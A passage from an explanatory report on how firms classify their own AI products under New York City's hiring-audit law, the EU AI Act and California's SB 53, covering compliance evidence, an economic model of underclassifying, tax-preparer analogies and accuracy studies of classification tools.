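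### New York City and the missing notices

Colorado's law has produced no evidence yet, but New York City has had a similar rule since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on the employer even though it usually rents the software.

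The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the sorter passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may point to discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

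An employer has to do any of this only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two supermarket chains buy the same tool. The law applies to the chain that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and two other criteria 30 per cent each, but not to the chain that weights all three equally. A rejected applicant cannot find out the weights. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role, and describes proposed state legislation that would close this loophole.

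In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. They recruited 155 students from a lecture class at Cornell University, trained them for an hour, and had them look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The team then checked what the students had found and removed documents that were neither audits nor notices, such as diversity statements.

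Researchers covered 391 employers, 267 of which were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Among those 267, they found 14 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 12 notices to candidates (about 4 per cent). Including the employers with no current vacancy in the city, the totals were 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The sample came mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is skewed towards professional jobs and we can learn little from it about employers such as restaurants. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. The rate among all employers in the city could well be lower.

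The figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, or may have one and not know about the law or have decided that the law does not cover it. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have received an audit and decided to keep it private. The students may also have missed an audit that was on the website, and they could not see any notices sent by email because they did not apply for the jobs. Some of these employers are obeying the law and some are breaking it. For those that decided the law did not cover them, whether they are breaking it depends on how their recruiters use the software.

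Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complies but never that it does not. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many employers the law covers, and only the employers have the information to work that out.

The consumer group Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Another had posted an audit with a disclaimer saying the law did not actually cover its tool. All 23 could be right, but employers that read the definition hoping to be exempt would likely have given the same answer.

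The published audits give a stronger hint that employers were selective about what they posted. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since publishing it could help a rejected candidate sue. They might prefer to risk the city's fines, which come to at most USD 547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

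More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit under the law and had found 116, in 44 reports, by early November 2024, which is still a small number for the largest city in the United States.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of that enforcement and judged it "ineffective", according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to the website AI Audits USA. These were only potential violations, and one company may account for several, but the gap is large enough that the department's count is poor evidence that employers were complying.

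The department's difficulties were partly the same as the students'. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that it handled complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Relying on complaints suits this law poorly in any case, because applicants who never learn that software ranked their applications won't know to complain.

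The EU's register should reduce this uncertainty for providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption. But if a provider decides that its system's use is not on the list, the system's absence from the register will be as hard to interpret as a missing notice in New York.

### Developers who rate their own models

Regulation of the most powerful models depends less on what a system is for than on how much computing went into it or what it can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learned from), and then by six. A model with 100 billion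 parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would put it over.

The provider measures its own model against the threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model carries no systemic risk, but the Commission decides, and it can also designate a model on its own initiative. Developers of the largest models therefore cannot exempt themselves without anyone's agreement, as the makers of the application sorter can. For a breach, they can be fined as much as a large company can be for most other breaches of the Act.

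A compute threshold is hard for developers to interpret in their own favour, but it measures danger only crudely. Several large developers therefore also set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents. Each company writes its own thresholds and tests its own models against them.

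California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these documents some legal weight. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires those with annual revenue above USD 500 million to publish a framework and follow it. No state agency assigns the ratings, but the attorney general can sue a company that departs from its own framework, for up to USD 1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had sincerely persuaded itself that its model was safe would meet the good-faith condition but might fail the reasonableness one. The exception is clearer than the EU's "in order to circumvent" test.

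An outside body has since tested one prominent self-rating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, in a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.

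OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. It then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore decided both which class the model belonged to and whether it met that class's requirements. The EU Act treats these as separate decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its own test results on 1 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute found the results supported the "Critical" rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation firm Irregular, found a sharp increase in capability over OpenAI's earlier model, but no success on the tasks in Irregular's hardest category. Words such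 as "many" and "well-protected" are loose enough to fit both results, and a company that wanted a lower rating might have cited Irregular's.

OpenAI chose the rating that delayed it, and an independent test supported that choice. This is good evidence that a developer can rate its own model honestly when the capability is obvious. It is weaker evidence about underclassification, because the highest rating also advertises a model's capability, and because the institute was checking a model that its developer had already declared dangerous. An outside examination of models that their developers had placed just below a threshold would be a harder test.

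## When does a firm gain by choosing too low a class?

If the founders call their application sorter a preparatory tool, they save the cost of the high-risk duties, but an authority may overrule them later. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, gave economists their usual way of weighing such a choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit, allowing for the chance of punishment, exceeds what the same time and money would bring in elsewhere. On this view, a difference in benefits and costs is enough to explain why one person offends and another of similar character doesn't.

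In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax, where people also assess themselves. Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998), in *Tax Compliance*, review the model and the evidence on it. A taxpayer with income y and tax rate t hides an amount z. Without an audit, the taxpayer keeps an extra tz. With an audit, which has probability p, the taxpayer pays the tax after all, plus a penalty θ on each unit hidden. The taxpayer chooses z to make this as large as possible:

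(1 − p) · u[y(1 − t) + tz] + p · u[y(1 − t) − θz]

Here u is the value the taxpayer puts on the money left over. A taxpayer can choose how much income to hide, but a product is either high-risk or not, which makes the arithmetic easier. Classification is therefore closer to the decision whether to evade at all, which *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, calls the extensive margin.

### The break-even chance of detection

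Let C be the compliance cost that a firm avoids with the lower class, F the penalty and lost trust if an authority catches it, and p the chance that one does. An honest firm pays C. A firm that underclassifies pays nothing if it gets away with it, and F + C if it doesn't, since it must then meet the requirements as well. Underclassifying is cheaper on average when

C > p(F + C), which is the same as p < C / (F + C)

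If C is EUR 200,000 and F is EUR 3 million (both invented figures), the break-even p is 200,000 / 3,200,000, or 6.25 per cent. If the firm puts its chance of detection at 5 per cent, underclassifying costs it EUR 160,000 on average, which is EUR 40,000 less than classifying correctly. At 10 per cent, underclassifying costs EUR 320,000 on average, which is EUR 120,000 more.

Most of that EUR 3 million would have to come from lost trust, because the founders' maximum fine is only EUR 60,000. If their customers never heard about the case, or didn't care, F would be EUR 60,000 and the break-even p would rise to 77 per cent. No market surveillance authority is likely to catch three-quarters of offenders, so the main deterrent for a firm of this size is the prospect that the supermarket chain cancels its contract.

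The Act spares a firm the fine for an honest mistake that it corrects in time. If the firm also loses no customers, F is zero and the condition becomes C > pC, which holds for any p below 100 per cent. A firm in real doubt about its class then does best to pick the lower one and wait for an objection. Late compliance may cost more, for example if the founders have to rebuild a product that recruiters already use. If it costs twice as much, waiting pays only while p is below 50 per cent.

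The formula also assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, so halving the chance of detection and doubling the total loss cancel out. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so Becker's analysis implies that rare inspections with heavy penalties would be the cheapest way to deter people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the chance of detection, and those who dislike it respond more to the size of the loss. The EU's lower cap for small firms leaves an understaffed AI authority little room to rely on heavy penalties.

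### What tax returns say about the formula

The formula predicts tax behaviour badly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995. The usual civil penalty was 20 per cent of the underpayment, and only 4.1 per cent of taxpayers whose returns the IRS reassessed after an audit received any penalty. Even if every detected offender had paid the 20 per cent, the break-even p would be 1 / 1.2, or 83 per cent, so the formula predicts that nearly everyone would have cheated. Yet the IRS estimated that Americans reported 91.7 per cent of the income they should have reported for 1992.

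Much of the reason people report their income accurately is that others report it too. Employers, banks and pension funds send the IRS figures covering about three-quarters of income. People whose income nobody else reports understate their tax by more. In the 1988 audits, the average understatement was USD 827 for sole proprietors and USD 1,058 for farmers, against USD 289 for taxpayers as a whole. Surveys also find that most people greatly overestimate their chance of an audit, especially those who feel a strong duty to pay. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that audits and penalties deter some evasion, but that it is unclear how much.

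A provider's classification looks more like a farmer's accounts, which the farmer reports himself, than a salary, which an employer also reports to the tax authority. A supermarket that uses a provider's sorting software knows whether it ranks people, but has no routine duty to tell the regulator. The formula for when a firm gains by choosing too low a class is probably more useful for seeing which way a change pushes firms than for predicting how many will cheat.

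The 1988 audits also suggest a way to separate mistakes from evasion. About 40 per cent of households had underpaid, 53 per cent had paid correctly and 7 per cent had overpaid. Andreoni and colleagues assume that overpayments are errors, and that honest errors are as likely to go one way as the other. If so, 7 of the 40 percentage points of underpayment are also errors, and about two-thirds of households meant to pay the right amount. One could do the same with AI products by counting the harmless ones that their makers had placed in the high-risk class. The assumption of symmetry would need checking, though, since a confusing exemption might produce more honest errors in one direction than the other.

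### Unclear rules and expert help

p combines the chance that an authority examines the product with the chance that it then finds the class wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authority examines one product in ten. If the rule is clear and the authority overturns 90 per cent of the wrong classes it examines, p is 9 per cent, which is above the 6.25 per cent break-even, so underclassifying doesn't pay. If the rule is vague and the firm can defend its reading half the time, p is only 5 per cent and underclassifying pays. Vagueness probably lowers F as well, because the authority will find it harder to show that the firm meant to evade the rule.

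Complexity can also make people more cautious. In a theoretical model by Kate Krause, which Andreoni and colleagues discuss, some taxpayers facing a complicated rule give up a credit they may deserve, some claim it without checking, and others pay for advice. A cautious founder might similarly accept the high-risk class for a simple filing tool, but that would cost the firm much more than giving up a credit costs most households.

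*Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance* (Klepper, Mazur and Nagin, 1991) examines the adviser's part in this. It uses IRS tabulations to study how noncompliance on each line of the tax return varied with the use of a paid preparer and with how clear the law was on that line. Preparers seemed to improve compliance where the law was clear, as it is for wages and salaries, and to worsen it on less clear items, such as employees' business expenses. The theory is that an expert knows how to use an unclear rule to reduce the client's penalty if an auditor objects.

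In the sorter's case, an expert would tell the founders plainly that a ranking tool is high-risk, and then help them argue that a tool that only "groups" candidates is preparatory.

Taxpayers choose whether to hire a preparer, and those who intend to claim doubtful expenses have more reason to pay for help. Returns done by preparers could therefore show more noncompliance even if the preparers had no influence. Brian Erard tried to correct for this with about 14,000 returns from 1979, using a statistical model that estimated the choice of preparer and the amount of noncompliance together. Returns by lawyers and certified accountants still showed more noncompliance. Leviner writes in *The Role Tax Preparers Play in Taxpayer Compliance* that Erard's estimates imply noncompliance rises about 4.5-fold when a taxpayer switches from preparing the return alone to using one of these professionals,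 but only 15 per cent with other preparers.

Leviner's own results are less clear-cut. They come from thorough IRS audits of 3,457 returns for 1999, all of which claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. On returns that included business profits, which Leviner treats as legally ambiguous, auditors changed the income figure on 71 per cent of those prepared by accountants and lawyers and 78.5 per cent of those prepared by the taxpayers themselves. Returns prepared by enrolled agents, whom the IRS licenses, needed correction slightly less often than self-prepared ones, but the average correction was larger (USD 6,035 against USD 5,248). Some critics also doubt that ambiguity explains much of this. The law on a sole proprietor's income is complicated but mostly clear, so a plumber who leaves out cash payments isn't exploiting a vague provision.

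All these studies count a return as wrong when the auditor disagrees with it. On an ambiguous item the preparer may have been right, so some of the measured noncompliance could be good advocacy. A study that compared firms' classifications with an authority's would have the same problem.

### Is software a kind of preparer?

A compliance assistant resembles a paid tax preparer in some ways. Both supply legal knowledge that the client lacks, work from facts that the client provides, and depend on clients who can go elsewhere. *Can Tax Agents Support Tax Compliance in Low-Income Countries* (Occhiali and Kalyango, 2021) reports that about half of the tax agents in one small Australian survey said clients had threatened to dismiss them if they didn't follow instructions. But in a larger survey of Australian taxpayers, most preferred a low-risk adviser, while about 26 per cent wanted an agent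 skilled in aggressive tax planning.

Preparers can also tell clients what an authority cares about. Occhiali and Kalyango describe a 1989 study by Klepper and Nagin of a 1984 campaign in Pennsylvania to make people pay estimated tax. Taxpayers' use of a preparer helped predict whether they started paying. Software could pass on an authority's priorities faster, since a vendor can show every user new guidance with one update.

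But a human preparer has something to lose. American preparers who aid an understatement of tax face penalties of their own, and over half of the Australian agents had at some point stopped serving particular clients. The founders' lawyer will also remember that the product ranked candidates last week. An assistant that starts each session afresh won't remember this, and its vendor doesn't sign the founders' declaration. Leviner notes that when the IRS began to require paid preparers to register in 2011, the new rules left out tax software.

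The part of Klepper and colleagues' finding about clear rules carries over most easily to classification assistants. An assistant can apply the profiling rule every time, so the firm will have to describe its product differently to get another answer. The tax data can't show whether an assistant would exploit an unclear rule, because that depends on how its vendor built it and on what the user types.

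### What a tool can change

A good tool can reduce honest mistakes. Founders who have never heard of the profiling rule will find out about it, and makers of harmless products may learn that they qualify for an exemption. Errors against one's own interest are not rare. In a 1987 survey, about a quarter of American taxpayers said they had not taken a credit or deduction they felt entitled to. The tool does not change C, F or p in the formula, but it helps firms that would have paid C if they had known they owed it.

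The software can also let a firm repeat the classification with little expense or effort. A firm that consults another lawyer must pay another fee and explain the whole case again, but it can redo a questionnaire in ten minutes.

The software could make detection more or less likely. An assistant that kept every draft, and from which an authority could order the records, would raise p, because the records would show when "ranks" was changed to "organises". One that helped the firm write a consistent and well-argued file would lower p. The authority might also learn to respond to the report itself. *Expert Opinions and Taxpayer Compliance* (1989) considers whether a tax agency should audit taxpayers differently if they obtained a supporting opinion. In a related model, *Equilibrium Enforcement and Compliance in the Presence of Tax Practitioners* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1991) found that where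 taxpayers prefer to use a practitioner, practitioner use is associated with lower compliance and higher audit rates. If the same held for AI, firms with a favourable software report would eventually be inspected more often.

A firm that can produce a report also appears to have acted in good faith, which gives it an answer to the charge that it set out to circumvent the Act. If the report cut the expected F from EUR 3 million to EUR 1 million, the break-even p would rise from 6.25 to 16.7 per cent, with no change in the product or the chance of detection. Courts and regulators elsewhere have given credit for such evidence. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that several branches of American law reduce a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance structure, although there is little evidence that these structures reduce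 misconduct.

### How far result shopping gets a firm

Suppose a tool gives a wrong "not high-risk" verdict on 20 per cent of descriptions of a product that is really high-risk. (This figure is also invented.) If each rewording is an independent try, the chance that all n tries come back "high-risk" is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrong verdict is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That gives 67 per cent for five tries and 89 per cent for ten. The firm needs five tries on average to get its verdict.

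Independence is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for near-identical wordings. If the founders change "ranks applicants" to "ranks candidates" and the tool gives consistent answers, ten tries are little more likely to produce an error than one. The chance of an error may also depend more on the product than on the wording. Suppose half of all high-risk products are never classed too low, and the other half are classed too low on 40 per cent of tries. The average chance of an error on the first try is still 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one error is now 46 per cent over five tries and just under 50 per cent over ten, because rewording never changes the result for the first half.

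However, founders who want a particular verdict don't reword at random. If the report explains that the product is high-risk because it ranks people, they know which word to remove. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed* (2025) describes this dilemma for experts who can withhold approval but can't dictate what a firm does. Revealing too much lets the firm game the standard, but saying too little wastes their expertise. An explanation that teaches an honest firm the law may therefore also raise a motivated firm's success rate above the figure for independent attempts.

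An inspector who sees only the final report also cannot tell how many times the firm tried. If the tool clears 90 per cent of descriptions of lower-risk products and 20 per cent of descriptions of high-risk ones, a favourable report after a single try is 4.5 times as likely for a lower-risk product, so it is decent evidence. After ten independent tries, nearly every lower-risk product has at least one favourable report, but so do 89 per cent of the high-risk ones. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and the report provides almost no evidence that the product is lower-risk.

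Charging for each try wouldn't necessarily stop firms from trying repeatedly for a favourable verdict. With C at EUR 200,000, F at EUR 3 million and a 3 per cent chance of detection, underclassifying saves a firm EUR 104,000 on average. If the firm would only risk it with a favourable verdict, a try with a 20 per cent chance of producing one is worth up to EUR 20,800. Most lawyers would charge less than that for an opinion. A record of earlier tries seems a more promising deterrent than a fee.

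### Fewer honest errors, more motivated ones

A tool that helps honest firms choose the right class can thus also help other firms choose the wrong one. Consider only products that really are high-risk, and call it a miss when a firm places one in a lower class. Let m be the share of firms with such products that are motivated, meaning they want the lower class and lean towards it, knowingly or not.

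With invented numbers again, suppose that honest firms miss 30 per cent of the time without a tool and 12 per cent with one. Motivated firms miss 50 per cent of the time without a tool. With one they miss 80 per cent of the time, because some that would have hesitated now have a report to cite. The total rates are

without the tool: 0.30(1 − m) + 0.50m = 0.30 + 0.20m

with the tool: 0.12(1 − m) + 0.80m = 0.12 + 0.68m

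The tool reduces misses if 0.12 + 0.68m < 0.30 + 0.20m. This simplifies to 0.48m < 0.18, so m must be below 37.5 per cent. More generally, if the tool lowers the honest miss rate by g and raises the motivated miss rate by h, the break-even share is g / (g + h), which here is 0.18 / 0.48.

| Motivated share | Misses per 1,000 without the tool | Misses per 1,000 with the tool | Of those with the tool, by motivated firms |
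|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 340 | 256 | 160 |
| 37.5 per cent | 375 | 375 | 300 |
| 60 per cent | 420 | 528 | 480 |

In the first row, the tool cuts total misses by a quarter, but misses by motivated firms rise from 100 to 160, and these firms will have better paperwork than before. If a regulator considered a motivated miss twice as bad as an honest one, perhaps because it is harder to find and correct, the break-even share would fall to about 23 per cent.

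The trade-off exists only if the tool raises the miss rate among motivated firms, and it might not. Founders who have half persuaded themselves that "preparatory" is the right word may find that harder to believe after a plain "high-risk" result. If the tool cut the miss rate among motivated firms from 50 per cent to 45, for example, it would reduce misses whatever the value of m.

Almost none of these quantities has been measured for AI providers, and the 50 and 80 per cent figures are guesses. The maximum fines are known, but not how much business a firm would lose. Nobody can observe p under the EU Act until the high-risk duties apply, though New York City's poor record of finding violations suggests it may be low. Researchers have tested the accuracy of some classification tools, which is relevant to the 12 per cent figure, but they mostly used descriptions not written by firms with a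 stake in the result.

The motivated share, m, matters most, and the nearest measured figure comes from tax, where about a third of American households seem to have underpaid on purpose. If m is one third, the hypothetical tool would reduce misses only from 367 to 347 per 1,000, which is hardly worth having. The true share among AI firms could be well above a third, because the tax audits counted people as honest even if they would have hidden some wages had their employer not already reported them.

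## How do the classification tools work, and how accurate are they?

Some classification tools use fixed rules, some use a language model, and some use both. The design determines what information the firm has to enter, and therefore where the firm can describe its system in a flattering way.

The simplest design is a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a result. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, still a beta version, works this way. So does a tool of the same name from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that built it independently of the EU. Users pick from ready-made answers instead of typing a description such as "organises applications". The founders of the sorting firm therefore have to decide for themselves whether their software performs a "preparatory task", and any slant in the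 result comes from that decision.

The institute publishes the tool's full question logic as a flowchart. This lets outsiders check the tool for errors, but it also lets a founder see in advance which answers lead out of the high-risk class. The tool stores no answers unless the user asks for the results by email, which protects privacy but leaves no record of abandoned attempts.

Someone has to update a decision tree by hand. The institute's list of changes includes a March 2024 fix for an error that had kept deployers from seeing one set of their obligations. The latest entry is from July 2025, a year before the EU changed the definition of a safety component, and the tool's stated basis is still the June 2024 text. So the maker of a lift controller could answer every question correctly and get an outdated result.

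A second design gives a language model the relevant parts of the law. Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues describe one such tool in *TAI Scan Tool*. It converts each article of the AI Act and the firm's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then passes the description to the model, along with the articles whose numbers are closest to those of the description, and the model names a risk class. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and its main purpose is to stop the model from inventing law.

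The firm chooses its role from a menu and describes the domain, the type of system, the input data and the intended use, mostly in free text. The founders *can* type "organises applications for review" here. None of the five fields covers whether the software profiles people.

Before reaching those fields, the user must complete a page of checkboxes about prohibited and high-risk practices. Ticking a high-risk use ends the assessment with the result "high-risk", but the user can untick it and proceed to the fuller assessment. Davvetas and colleagues say that being able to change answers helps developers learn the Act's definitions, and it probably does. But the checkboxes also mean that, on the website, the language model only assesses products whose makers have already said they are not high-risk. The researchers had to bypass the website to test the tool on one prohibited and two high-risk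 scenarios. The tool classified all three correctly, along with a low-risk video game, but the articles it listed for the two high-risk scenarios did not include Article 6, which contains the classification rules.

Hybrids combine fixed rules with a model. In one version, the rules decide and the model explains the result in plain language. In another, used by *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in a firm's compliance, fixed rules settle the 68 per cent of cases where the evidence is clear, and a language model judges the rest. A hybrid for classification could have a model read the firm's documents for facts, such as whether the software scores people, and use rules to determine the legal consequences. It would then apply the profiling rule every time. However, it could still miss facts if the documents were incomplete, for example if the founders uploaded the manual but forgot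 the brochure.

Every classification tool depends on the provider's own account of what its system is for, because the legal classification does too. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells firms to begin with the intended purpose "as specified by the provider".

### One decision tree, question by question

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a decision tree from the final text of the Act and had two legal experts check it. The founders' sorter, in the version that ranks candidates, would go through it like this:

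| Question | Honest answer for the ranking tool | A convenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply where the system is sold or used, and does an exemption (military use, research) cover it? | It applies, with no exemption | The same |
| Is it an AI system, which infers its responses and doesn't only follow fixed rules? | Yes | "It only follows the criteria that recruiters set" |
| Is it intended for a prohibited practice? | No | The same |
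| Is it, or is it a safety component of, a product that needs an outside conformity assessment? | No | The same |
| Is its use on the Act's list? | Yes, recruitment | "It is a general text tool" |
| Does one of the Article 6(3) conditions apply? | No | "Yes, it performs a preparatory task" |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | "No, it only calculates a match" |
| Does it interact with people directly, generate content, or recognise emotions? | Probably not | The same |

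The last row covers transparency duties, which can apply to a system in addition to the high-risk ones. The founders can move their system out of the high-risk class by changing either one answer near the top or the two answers about the Article 6(3) conditions and profiling. In both cases the tree applies the law correctly to their answers, so the experts' check of its logic does little to guarantee accurate results.

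The tool also has text boxes where users can give reasons for their answers. The reasons don't affect the result, but participants liked the boxes, particularly when they were unsure of an answer. An inspector might like them too, since a written reason such as "it only calculates a match" is easier to question than a ticked box.

### What practitioners did with it

Schnitzer and colleagues, all three of whom work at Siemens, tested the tree with employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first phase, 11 practitioners each classified an AI system from their own work, sharing their screens while at least two of the researchers watched. One system checked video from train carriages for fights, and another was a chatbot that answered questions about cybersecurity.

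Several of the difficulties came from the law. Participants were often unsure whether they had an "AI system". "Safety component" meant different things in the AI Act and in machinery law, so an engineer who knew the machinery definition could give a wrong answer without noticing. Participants also had to know the details of any of 20 other EU laws that might cover a product to say whether it needed an outside assessment.

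Several participants also misread the question about prohibited practices. They considered how somebody might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended use, and often chose the wrong class as a result. This mistake is a cautious one because it would put a product in too high a risk class, and people with a launch date to protect might be less inclined to make it.

Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up questionnaire. In half of the responses, participants agreed that they felt confident using the tool by themselves, and in a quarter they reported trouble with the wording of the questions. The researchers had sometimes explained a question when asked, so the true difficulty was probably greater.

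In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool alone after a short tutorial. Afterwards, 21 said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about other EU product law. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Six people (about 9 per cent) opened an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire respondents agreed most strongly with the statement about having an expert available. Perhaps most people had an easy case and were glad to know that help existed, though a firm of a dozen people would have no such expert on staff.

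The second phase recorded time, clicks and questionnaire answers, but none of these show whether the 67 participants reached the right class. Someone who quickly and confidently misclassified a ranking tool as "preparatory" would look the same in the data as someone who classified a filing tool correctly. The researchers chose to study the conditions under which people can use the rules because an earlier study had already concentrated on accuracy.

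In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) found that their decision tree, based on a draft of the Act, made people without legal training faster and more accurate at classifying systems. This is the best evidence that a simple tool can reduce honest mistakes. It is consistent with Schnitzer and colleagues' observation that most difficulties came from not knowing what a term meant or which law to look at.

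Hanif and colleagues also found that the decision tree helped all participants justify decisions they had made intuitively. This gives users proper legal reasons when their intuition is right, but it would also give the founders reasons for their intuition that their sorter is harmless. An accuracy test with neutral participants measures how often the initial intuition is wrong. However, these participants, unlike the founders, have no particular reason to favour a low risk classification.

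### Precision and recall

Researchers have tested language models on classification in larger numbers than people, mostly because models are cheaper. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, assembled 339 short descriptions of AI systems and ran a retrieval system on them with the same components as the TAI Scan Tool. They reported two measures for each class:

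precision = systems correctly given the label / all systems given the label

recall = systems correctly given the label / all systems that should have it

For the high-risk class, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.88. The set contained 86 high-risk systems, so a recall of 0.88 means that the tool found 76 of them and missed 10. A precision of 0.82 means that it used the label 93 times, 17 of them wrongly. The same arithmetic gives the counts for the other classes:

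| Class | Descriptions | Correctly labelled | Missed | Wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 62 | 8 | 10 |
| High-risk | 86 | 76 | 10 | 17 |
| Limited risk (mainly transparency duties) | 84 | 74 | 10 | 70 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29 | 70 | 1 |

Missing a high-risk system is worse than raising a false alarm, because the people the system affects lose all the protections of the high-risk class, while a false alarm costs the firm money and the firm can ask a lawyer to review it. Recall for high-risk systems therefore matters most. But the tool may have classed some of the 10 systems it missed as prohibited, which is too high rather than too low, and the published figures don't show which classes it gave them.

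At least 79 of the tool's 98 errors, about four in five, put a system in too high a risk class. The 70 minimal-risk systems it misclassified can only have been placed too high. It wrongly classified just one system as minimal-risk, so at least nine of the 10 limited-risk systems it misclassified must have been placed too high as well.

Part of the reason may be the researchers' question to the model, which asked for a rationale covering privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties. Some of Schnitzer's participants had also considered misuse, but the Act's test is narrower. Most of the errors also concern the line between limited and minimal risk, where a mistake has comparatively minor consequences for a firm.

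Precision depends on the share of systems that are high-risk, which was a quarter in this set. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent, although in a survey of 113 European start-ups cited by the Future of Life Institute, 33 per cent thought their own systems would be high-risk. The tool raised a false alarm on 17 of the 253 systems that were not high-risk, or 6.7 per cent. If a tool with these rates examined 1,000 products, of which 100 were high-risk, it would find 88 of the 100 and raise about 60 false alarms among the other 900. Precision would fall to 59 per cent, with recall unchanged. A founder who got a "high-risk" result from such a tool would have fair grounds for asking a lawyer to check it, but could also easily dismiss it.

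### Who wrote the test cases?

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the descriptions in this benchmark. The researchers gave it the relevant articles, asked for examples of a particular class, and treated that class as the correct answer. One description of a prohibited system says it nudges shoppers towards products with high profit margins "without their conscious awareness". This is close to the wording of the Act's ban, and a sales department would not describe its product that way. The 88 per cent is therefore the tool's recall when the description states the legally important fact in nearly the law's own words. A real firm might leave that fact out, or might never have thought about it. Davvetas and colleagues also found ambiguous cases in the prohibited and high-risk groups and say that legal experts still need to validate the benchmark.

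In the founders' case, the classification depends on how they describe their product. Unless a benchmark includes two descriptions of the same product, it can't measure how often "organises applications" would avoid a high-risk classification when "ranks applicants" would not.

*Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) tested a generative AI checker that retrieves legal texts on more realistic uses, including hiring, medical diagnostics, city traffic management and face recognition in shops. Expert reviewers thought it good at assessing risk levels and useful before an audit, but weaker on highly technical questions and on those involving several laws at once. These cases are suitable for testing whether a tool can explain the obligations, but less useful for measuring how often it misses high-risk systems. All four lie in or near areas the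 Act singles out, so a tool that called everything high-risk might have done rather well on them.

### A rule engine that errs towards the low class

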